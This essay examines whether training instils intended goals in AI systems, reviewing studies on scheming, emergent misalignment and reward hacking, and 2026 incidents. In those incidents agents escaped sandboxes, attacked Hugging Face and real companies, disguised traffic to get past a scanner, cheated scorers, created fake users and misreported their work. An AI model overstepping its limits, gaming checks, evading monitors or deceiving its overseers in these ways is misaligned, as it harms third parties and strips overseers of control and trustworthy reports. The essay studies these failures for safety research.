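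In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, examined how well the method carries over to new situations. They trained models on principles that forbid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then ran 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, that were unlike the training ones. In these evaluations, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% before the training to 0.4% after it. This is good evidence that teaching principles can help with cases missing from the training.

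The models' written reasoning often showed that they recognised the situation as a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. A model with the goal "act openly" and one with the goal "act openly when this looks like a test" would behave the same way in every test they recognised. More tests of that kind therefore cannot show which goal a model has learned. The difference would matter in ordinary use, which no test can fully reproduce. Additional adversarial testing also revealed some remaining misbehaviour.

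### Whether reasons work better than examples

Kutasov and colleagues compared reasons with examples more directly. They used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude 4 models had sometimes done such things, and the researchers attributed this mostly to a gap in the training cases, since nearly all the safety training had consisted of conversation, while the dilemmas required the model to use software tools. They add that they cannot train on every scenario in which Claude might misbehave.

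They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of text and averaged the results over the three kinds of dilemma. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word:

| Additional training | Tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas | about 30 million | 15% |
| Declining, with reasoning about ethics and values | about 30 million | about 3% |
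| Declining with such reasoning, in a larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good conduct alone helped surprisingly little, even though they all showed an assistant resisting a temptation very like those in the test. Examples in which the assistant also discussed its values worked much better. This discussion was in the model's visible responses, because the researchers had switched off its private thinking.

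The advice data are more important for unforeseen cases. In those conversations Claude only discussed a user's dilemma, yet the training changed how Claude acted when it faced a dilemma itself. It also improved the model's results in a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Anthropic had trained an earlier commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on artificial dilemmas resembling the blackmail test. This made the test less informative, because the model hardly ever blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations far from its training.

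These experiments don't fully isolate the effect of giving reasons. To produce the advice data, Claude wrote an answer and then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewritten answers may have been more careful or thorough, which could have contributed to the lower rate. Kutasov and colleagues chose models that had finished pretraining before the blackmail scenario became public, so it could not have been in their pretraining data, but the models could still have identified it as a likely test.

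Training on documents can also help, even when they contain no examples of the model answering anyone. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on text about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In other experiments, the improvement persisted after reinforcement learning.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a similar comparison on small open models, using three simpler behaviours: putting the final answer in a box, showing concern for animal welfare where it was relevant, and resisting shutdown. The researchers taught the first on mathematics problems and then looked for it in other subjects. They report that training on the reason for a behaviour made it transfer better than training on examples alone. Developers can attach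 a reason to a bad behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, as well as to a good one, so a method that spreads behaviour more widely also makes teaching the wrong behaviour more harmful.

The experiment that bears most directly on the argument is in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). After pretraining but before the usual fine-tuning, the researchers trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents had described. The fine-tuning examples alone had left the values open, as the second premise says they can. The designers influenced those values without adding any cases to the fine-tuning, by changing the model's inductive bias before it saw the examples.

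### How much of the parallel remains

Developers can give a model concepts and reasons, which weakens the parallel with evolution more than any other difference. Human motives are crude partly because selection had to work through rewards for particular events. A developer can describe an aim in words the model already understands, and the experiments with advice and documents indicate that this affects behaviour in situations quite unlike the training text. Developers can also correct a model repeatedly, retraining it within months of discovering a fault, whereas selection could not revise the human reward system in response to contraception before the next generation. The size of the gap in humans is therefore a poor basis for predicting its size in AI systems.

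Control over data and foresighted selection are also advantages, but they depend on what developers think to include and test. A breeder who always brings food will not learn whether her puppies like her for herself or for the food, however carefully she chooses among them. Developers also cannot choose the experiences a system will have with its users.

Training on reasons seems to improve behaviour in cases designers have not foreseen, so the fifth premise is too strong if it means that nothing designers do can achieve this. But designers find out how far the improvement extends mainly by testing the model on more cases, and a model that has learned to recognise tests may behave the same in all of them as one that has learned the intended principle.

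## How trained models have behaved in situations their training did not cover

Fine-tuning a language model on insecure code can change how it answers questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they trained several models on conversations in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code and also behaved toxically when asked about other subjects. The effect, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

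### Why the framing of the examples matters

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and these did not become toxic, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the change. The change also did not appear in models trained on conversations that presented insecure code as educational. This code had the same kinds of flaws, but the assistant had a good reason for writing them.

A plausible explanation is that training strengthens the kind of character that would have produced the examples. Someone who slips a security flaw into a stranger's program without mentioning it is careless or malicious, and might well give bad advice about money or medicine too, whereas someone who writes the same flaw for a lesson on computer security is being helpful. Human writing shows which traits tend to go together, so changing one trait in a model trained on that writing may change others.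 *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026) describes this as an inductive bias. "Write insecure code but otherwise behave normally" fits the examples as well as "behave badly" does, but training arrives at the broader solution more readily.

Whether this counts as goal misgeneralization depends on what the developer wanted. If she wanted sound code and used flawed examples by mistake, she misspecified the training signal, and the toxic answers also resulted from that mistake. If she wanted flawed code, perhaps to test a security scanner, her examples were correct, but the model still learned an unintended goal that affected its behaviour elsewhere.

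In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's real training programme in which those cheats worked. The model learned to *reward hack*, which means earning rewards without doing what the developers wanted. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to have good values and sabotage research code, although the training had rewarded none of these things. Rewarding the cheats was a case of misspecification, but nobody could have predicted the sabotage by looking at which programming answers had earned rewards.

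Safety training on ordinary conversations made this model behave well in conversation, but the model still misbehaved when using software tools. A developer who tested it only by chatting would have concluded the problem was solved. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns more generally that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it.

A more successful remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but mostly did not develop the other misbehaviour. Inoculation prompting, as this method is known, seems to work for the same reason as the educational framing, since cheating with permission does not suggest a bad character. Maxime Riché and a co-author argued in February 2026 that some of its apparent success instead comes from models learning to behave differently depending on whether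 the instruction is present.

If a model's values tend to change together, developers can improve its behaviour in situations they never listed by teaching it good conduct in a few. The advice conversations that Kutasov and colleagues used at Anthropic may have worked this way. But a fault in the rewards for programming tasks can also worsen how a model treats people who never ask it for code. One sentence of framing may determine whether training improves or worsens behaviour elsewhere, and a developer could easily overlook its importance.

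Training seems to favour those goals that fit the training examples and together form a recognisable human character. The developer still has to work out which character her examples suggest.

### Good conduct and known faults

People constantly ask language models for things that no developer anticipated, and the models usually respond sensibly. Evan Hubinger, now a researcher at Anthropic, did much to explain how learned goals could go wrong as lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Yet he conceded in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) that most current language models are pretty well aligned, although he remained very worried about future ones.

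Most unplanned requests, however, are new only in ways that don't matter. For example, a model doesn't need separate training to write a wedding speech for a plumber. Good behaviour on such requests is weaker evidence of how a model will behave when the intended goal and a likely proxy call for different actions. Users also can't report mistakes they don't notice.

Developers can also train out a fault once they know about it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do this for ten faults, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. The agents could read the scores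 and try again for up to 48 hours.

The researchers scored each attempt by how much of the possible improvement it achieved on a test:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model whose score rises from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had three to five tests for each fault and tried to maximize the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed. A geometric mean is zero if any of its values is zero, so an agent could not succeed with a method that left one of the tests unimproved. For example, a method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 40%.

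For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always reduced the fault in open-ended conversations with an automated auditor. When the agents worked on only one test for a fault, the improvement did not carry over, so variety seems to matter here, as it did in CoinRun.

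Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best had only about 2,400 examples, and the model trained on it scored 65% on an audit covering all ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

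This is good evidence that training can correct a fault in cases it did not include. However, Chen and colleagues named all ten faults in advance and chose ones that already had tests. Even the unseen test for sycophancy measured a fault they had already named. They acknowledge that the agents could not work on a failure that was unknown or too rare to have a test. They also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how the model in the reward-hacking study went wrong.

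The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by luck, but a few tried to hide a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed their code. None of the cheating affected the reported methods. The researchers had identified this fault in advance too, since they knew that such agents tend to cheat and had set up monitors to look for it.

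### A model that kept trying

By mid-2026, developers were giving models tasks that lasted hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test in which one such model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. The model was told to post its results only to Slack, the messaging service the company used, but the public benchmark's instructions were to submit results to GitHub, a code-sharing website. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then submitted its results to GitHub.

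OpenAI's earlier models had given up when they met a barrier of this kind. A model that respects a barrier behaves the same as one that would get round it but can't, so any difference appears only in a model with enough skill and persistence to succeed. This supports the premise that a system's own abilities can create situations in which pursuing a proxy and pursuing the intended goal lead to different behaviour. But the earlier models may not have had the new model's disposition to get round barriers, since its training may have instilled it.

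In another task, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it disguised what it was sending and told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI's controls mostly judged one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable on its own.

Part of the problem was incompetence. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept them within their limits for longer. A model that forgets an instruction has not necessarily acquired a different goal. But forgetting cannot explain the disguised message, because the model described the scanner as something to get past.

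OpenAI had not foreseen that tests designed for shorter tasks would miss these failures. It suspended access to the model, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, and reported that models which did better on them also behaved more safely in real use. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", which is very close to the premise that designers cannot list every situation in advance.

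### The Hugging Face incident

On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI published that account, its investigators connected the company's agents to an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability, and each was supposed to work alone in a closed environment. Some found ways to communicate and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research network. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

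The trouble began with tasks that the agents could not solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon found a way to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they got their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and received full marks.

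The instructions specified which method to use, and many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was not allowed, so they were not simply confused about what OpenAI wanted.

OpenAI attributes the incident to several patterns of behaviour, which do not all have the same cause. The cheating is a case of misspecification, because OpenAI found that complicated forms of it became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced them. The unauthorised communication looks more like goal misgeneralization. OpenAI had trained some agents to work together using a tool for that purpose, and it believes this generalized to agents without the tool. "Cooperate when you have permission" and "cooperate with any agent you can reach" could both fit that training. But serious cases of unauthorised communication also became more common during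 a training run, so the rewards may have encouraged them too.

No simple goal explains everything the agents did. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others, so passing was not their only goal. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, but went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents wrote that the attack was unethical and left, but Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in.

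OpenAI had not expected its agents to pool their work or to find unknown flaws in the software that contained them. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Its staff had noticed an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. The company later calculated that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

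After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise the systems around it. The rate at which models did this could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. This is reassuring for ChatGPT users, but because much of the good conduct depended on that software and those instructions, it is less reassuring about whether training had instilled a goal that would hold in every setting.

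Only OpenAI has offered explanations of how training produced this behaviour. The outside investigators' agreement with the company did not cover that question. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, the evaluation organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, wants future investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the causes.

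### Exercises that reached real systems

The attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. Each model's task was to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it access.

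The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A newer, internal model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

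If every target in an exercise is simulated, "attack whatever the exercise leads to" and "attack only simulated targets" call for the same actions. The faulty set-up included real targets, so the two goals called for different actions. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The false instructions excuse much of the models' behaviour, since a realistic target in such an exercise is normally still a simulation. They are a weaker excuse for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that the system was real. A goal that comes from the task can still be unintended, such as "find the hidden information, whoever owns the computer".

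Anthropic did not foresee that the test machines would be online or that a made-up company might share its name with a real one. Someone could have checked for both, which would not be possible with a technology nobody has invented. Anthropic says that testing the connections carefully beforehand, or monitoring the runs, might have prevented the incidents.

A few days later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise, so a faulty set-up cannot explain what the model did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one run, it mistook a stranger's software project for part of the target and submitted malicious code. When the developer rejected the code, the model created fake users to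 assure him that it was safe, but he refused again. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the model's behaviour a severe form of dishonesty that it had never seen in its own tests.

Anthropic then restarted the model many times from different points in the record of that run, sometimes adding a warning to the model's notes:

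| Where the replay started | What the researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Nothing | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Before the attack | A warning that real people could be harmed | Began the attack in 13% |
| During the attack | Nothing | Stopped of its own accord in 2% |
| During the attack | Clear evidence that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |

The same kind of information made a large difference before the attack and almost none once it was under way. Anthropic calls this "momentum", because the model's notes on its own progress made the plan look already approved. Training a model to heed a warning at the start of a task may therefore not teach it to heed one in the middle. The model also created the difficult situation itself by writing the notes it later relied on.

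Other models did better. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that three of them began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays from the same kind of starting point. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says that Anthropic and the AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better. Their training may have improved, or they may have been more likely to recognise a test. The same uncertainty affected the results of deliberative alignment.

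### How often such failures happen

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This is not the rate at which Claude attacks a real system when it has the chance, because most of those runs probably never brought a real target within reach, and nobody has published how many did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, that the company's first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records from many kinds of work and found no others as serious. This suggests that such incidents have been rare so far, but it does not show how often Claude would attack a real system when given the chance, since few of those records are likely to have involved a comparable opportunity.

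The share of agents that took part in the Hugging Face attack depends on which agents are counted. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, but about 58% of those that used the message board at any time. Among agents on the board during the attack, over 90% took part. A company deciding how closely to watch its next test might care most about the first figure, but the last is better evidence of what these models do when they meet a group of misbehaving agents. The 700 attackers are not 700 separate pieces of evidence, because the agents read and followed one another's messages.

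The AISI's nine runs out of 43 are easier to interpret, but they come from a model that had been asked to hack something and was running without its usual safeguards. They are little evidence of how it behaves in ordinary tasks, such as helping with a tax return. Published incidents are also a selected group, because companies investigate alarming events and seldom report uneventful weeks. This makes failure look more common than it is. But a model that pursues the wrong goal without causing visible trouble may never be reported.

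In laboratory studies the number of trials is known, but researchers often choose the conditions to produce a failure. Betley and colleagues chose to train on insecure code, and MacDiarmid and colleagues told their model how to cheat. Their results show that training can spread a fault widely, but not how often ordinary training does so. The successes are also selected, since Chen and colleagues studied faults that already had good tests and reported the best of many methods for each.

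Anthropic's replays come closer to measuring how often models go wrong, because several models each faced the same situation many times. But the researchers chose that situation because Mythos 5 had already gone wrong in it, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to Mythos 5. The other models' lower rates also do not show how they would behave in the situation where they are most likely to go wrong.

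## What reliability requires and whether failures can be corrected

Suppose a company is choosing between two AI assistants. The first makes a one-dollar mistake in one task out of a hundred, and the second makes a ten-million-dollar mistake in one task out of a million. The first fails 10,000 times as often, but its failures cost an average of one cent per task, compared with ten dollars for the second.

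A measure of reliability therefore has to weight failures by the harm they do:

expected harm per task = sum over all situations of (chance of the situation × chance of failure in it × harm from a failure)

Training instils the intended goal *reliably* if this sum, counting only failures caused by a wrong goal, is acceptably small. The sum covers only situations that will occur, so a system can be reliable even if it would behave terribly in some imaginable case. The sum also depends on how people use the system.

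### What a clean test record establishes

If a system fails in a fraction p of situations, and n tests are independent draws from those situations, the chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 tests, this is

0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05

If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. A system that fails 0.1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all, and a worse system would have a smaller chance. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of tests.

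A failure rate just under 0.1% still allows almost 1,000 failures a day in a system that handles a million tasks daily. A developer would need about three million clean tests to support a claim that the rate is below one in a million. Passing is also weaker evidence if she keeps training new versions until one passes. If each version fails 0.1% of the time, it has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests by luck. The chance that at least one of twenty such versions passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

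Tests are often less independent than they look. If a developer writes 30 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times, she has 3,000 tests. But if the model's behaviour depends on the scenario and not on the wording, they provide only as much evidence as 30 tests, and the upper limit she can place on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to nearly 10%.

She can do better by focusing her tests on dangerous situations. Suppose one task in 10,000 gives the system a real opportunity to do serious harm. If she runs 3,000 tests that all present such an opportunity and sees no failures, the results support a failure rate below 0.1% when the opportunity arises, which is less than one failure per ten million tasks overall. This works only if the opportunities she invents resemble the real ones. She cannot learn about situations her tests don't represent by running more tests of the same kind.

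The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Some models recognise tests and behave better when they do, as OpenAI and Apollo Research found. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those. If it fails in a fraction q of the situations it takes to be real, its failure rate in testing is (1 − r) × q. A clean record of 3,000 tests limits this product to 0.1%, which can leave q much higher:

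| Share of tests the model recognises | Highest failure rate in use that 3,000 clean tests leave open |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |
| All | 100% |

The developer rarely knows r, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. A model can also mistake real systems for a simulation, as Claude Mythos 5 did.

### How exact the goal has to be

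Yudkowsky and Soares expect even a slightly wrong goal to be disastrous in a sufficiently powerful system. Suppose a town has 100 units of labour to divide between food, housing and clean water. People need all three, so let the town's welfare be the three amounts multiplied together. An even split gives 33.3 × 33.3 × 33.3, or about 37,000.

Suppose a planning system's goal includes food and housing but leaves out water. If the system has little power, it might shift the split to 35 for food, 35 for housing and 30 for water, and welfare will fall by less than 1%. If it has complete control, the same mistaken goal will lead it to choose 50, 50 and 0, and welfare will fall to zero.

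This result depends on multiplying the amounts. If extra food could make up for a lack of water, the omission would do much less damage. The pessimistic view therefore assumes that people value many things that cannot replace one another, which is plausible but hard to prove.

In 2025 Carlsmith accepted this danger for the sake of argument, which is why he prefers systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. He thinks the usual argument for expecting an AI takeover applies about as well to a system with exactly the right long-term values, since power would help it realise them. He therefore doesn't want developers to build such a system either.

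A motive to reject certain actions differs from a motive to bring about an outcome. A person who refuses to lie will refuse now even if this means she will tell five lies later. She is not trying to minimize lies in the world, so she has no reason to seek power over other people's conversations. Carlsmith makes the same point by extending his comparison with image classifiers, where a slightly odd concept of a cat may do little harm in sorting photographs but matter a great deal in producing the most catlike image possible.

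He also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. This AI is safe if honesty and schmonesty agree in the dangerous situations it meets. Even where they disagree, it might do something strange without trying to seize power.

Carlsmith thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares also assume that taking over the world would be so easy for a superintelligent system that the slightest ambition would be enough to make it try. If people restrict what the system can do, its reluctance to act harmfully and its wish to avoid a failed attempt might outweigh its ambition. He considers this most realistic for systems of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help researchers make later ones safe.

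Yudkowsky and Soares reply in one of their online supplements that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith finds this plausible but not inevitable, because developers could increase a system's abilities only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then train and test it at its new level. They could also keep checking a random sample of its real tasks, so that it could not tell a dangerous task from one they were about to check.

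He leaves several problems open. Suppose a company tells an AI to make as much money as possible over ten years without breaking the law. The law limits how much money the system can make, so it may look for a harmful plan that is technically legal, which is Arbital's problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. If the system gives the law too little weight, a large enough profit will outweigh it. If the prohibition is absolute, the system may focus so heavily on avoiding the slightest chance of breaking the law that it does nothing useful.

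Carlsmith's answer also gives no extra protection against a system that fakes good behaviour until it has a real opportunity to misbehave. Developers still have to ensure that honest good behaviour in safe situations carries over to the first dangerous one. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that this can work, but he calls relying on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives extremely dangerous and wants people to find an alternative quickly.

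Even if a system only has to reject harmful options, it may have to do so almost every time. Suppose a system will meet 10,000 real opportunities to do irreversible harm. With a failure rate of 0.1%, it will fail about ten times. The rate has to be about one in a million for a 99% chance of no failures, and a developer relying only on tests would need three million tests without a failure to support that rate. If tight permissions reduce the number of opportunities to 100, a rate of one in 10,000 is enough, and 30,000 tests without a failure would support it. Limiting what a system can do therefore also reduces how much its developers have to prove about its goal.

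### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the pessimistic argument proves too much. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, on Overcoming Bias, he summarises it as the claim that training tells us little about what a mind will want outside its training, so we cannot predict what AI systems will want once they are far more powerful than we are, and most things they could want would lead them to kill us.

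Human descendants will change too, through culture and natural selection. If some of them change greatly and become much more powerful than the rest, we cannot predict what they will want either. The same reasoning implies that we should expect them to kill everyone else and should prevent them from being born.

Some people have told Hanson that AI differs from human descendants because it may change faster. He replies that culture also changes values quickly, and that he sees no reason to care how many years a change takes. Others say human desires are harder to reshape than an AI's, but he thinks culture makes people quite malleable.

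A commenter answered with an analogy from engineering. Most ways of putting iron together do not make a working engine, but a competent engineer can still change an engine's design and keep it running, although random changes will eventually stop it. In the same way, people who value joy can deliberately bring up others who value it.

This answer explains why someone can fear AI without fearing every new generation, but it does not separate the two cases as sharply as the commenter suggests. Much cultural change is unplanned, and AI developers do make deliberate choices. Children also start with human brains, while AI systems start with human writing, and the example of contraception cannot show how much each of these preserves. Hanson's objection therefore counts against the claim that any change in goals will destroy everything of value, but it does not show that designers can predict what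 a learned goal will lead to.

Hanson also doubts that people must exert all their influence on AI at the start. He suggests that people may have a long period in which to observe what AI systems do and reward some behaviours over others. If so, training does not have to succeed the first time.

### Repairing one model at a time

Many researchers who build these systems expect such a period. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, as saying that developers can improve their safeguards incrementally along with their models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough, goes further. He argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes, because no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. He points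 out that new models need a lot of capital and improve fairly slowly during training, and that progress so far has been smooth.

This approach works if a failure does limited damage, somebody notices it, and developers repair its cause. Those who doubt it point to the *first critical try*, the first time a system has a real chance of doing irreversible harm. All its earlier good behaviour came from situations in which it had no such chance. If it fails then, there may be nobody left who can correct it.

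Even a good record of catching faults may not be enough in that case. Suppose each new model has a 10% chance of a serious hidden fault, and developers find nine out of ten such faults before release. Each release then has a 1% chance of including one. Over twenty models, the chance that at least one fault gets through is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. That is a respectable record if developers can repair the damage, but not if a single failure would be permanent.

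Leike says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models are not really superhuman yet. Transformer reports that Hubinger also regards overseeing systems smarter than people as the crucial problem. If a model's work is too difficult for people to judge, they may mistake a failure for a success and reward it.

Developers can also notice a failure but fix a symptom instead of the underlying problem. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model that kept finding ways around its restrictions. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi replied that iterative development can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but that patching each symptom leaves them "sitting on a time bomb".

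Much therefore depends on whether serious failures appear first in a milder form. OpenAI had such warnings weeks before the Hugging Face attack, which is encouraging for Leike's approach, but it missed or failed to act on several of them.

### Aircraft and space probes

Aviation is the most encouraging precedent for learning from failure. In 1954 two Comet jet airliners broke up in flight. Investigators recovered wreckage, repeatedly pressurised another Comet's cabin in a tank of water until it burst, and traced the fault to metal fatigue. Manufacturers applied the findings to later aircraft. The crashes killed everyone on board, but other people were still free to investigate, and the crashes did not make the next aircraft more dangerous.

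The precedent has limits, because investigators could assume that the metal cabin would crack in a test tank as it did in the air, whereas a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in use. Air travel also became safe only after many fatal crashes, so it is reassuring only about failures that society can survive.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the comparison with space probes, which engineers cannot bring back for repair. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software gave its results in English units and another read them as metric. The error would have been trivial to fix on the ground.

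Engineers can correct a space probe after launch as long as they keep in contact with it. In 2024 they restored Voyager 1 from more than 20 billion kilometres away by moving some of its code out of a damaged chip. Developers can likewise repair an AI system as long as they control the computers it runs on and it does not stop them. Unlike a probe, though, an AI system with the wrong goal might have a reason to resist correction.

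The comparison with space probes is too pessimistic about most present failures, because developers can release a model to a few people, watch what happens and withdraw it, while a probe can be launched only once. The comparison is too optimistic about the worst case. After losing a probe, NASA could find out what had gone wrong and send other spacecraft to Mars, but nobody could do the equivalent after permanently losing control of AI.

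### What OpenAI caught in 2026

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company under heavy commercial pressure can stop training after a failure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. It held back its largest planned run for longer to gather more evidence of alignment from smaller ones. But the pauses followed the attack, so they are evidence only about preventing later failures. Smaller runs may also fail to reveal faults that appear only in more capable models.

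OpenAI now also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. According to Help Net Security, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in OpenAI's replay of the July attack, the new monitors raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. This is less impressive than it sounds, because OpenAI had improved the monitors after learning what the agents did.

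The second result comes from a new incident in September, when a model in training used a mistake in the network's set-up to reach the internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. This is better evidence that failures can be corrected, because the monitors detected the model using an opening nobody had foreseen. But the model was already on the internet by then. An hour, or even 18 minutes, may be too long if a future model can do irreversible harm in less.

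OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that training resumed on 1 October with additional safeguards. Later that month, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. It has been reviewing its models' past activity since the Hugging Face attack, which suggests it learned of many of these cases only afterwards.

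In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report on the reasons. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said this case was different from that of the models whose training it had paused.

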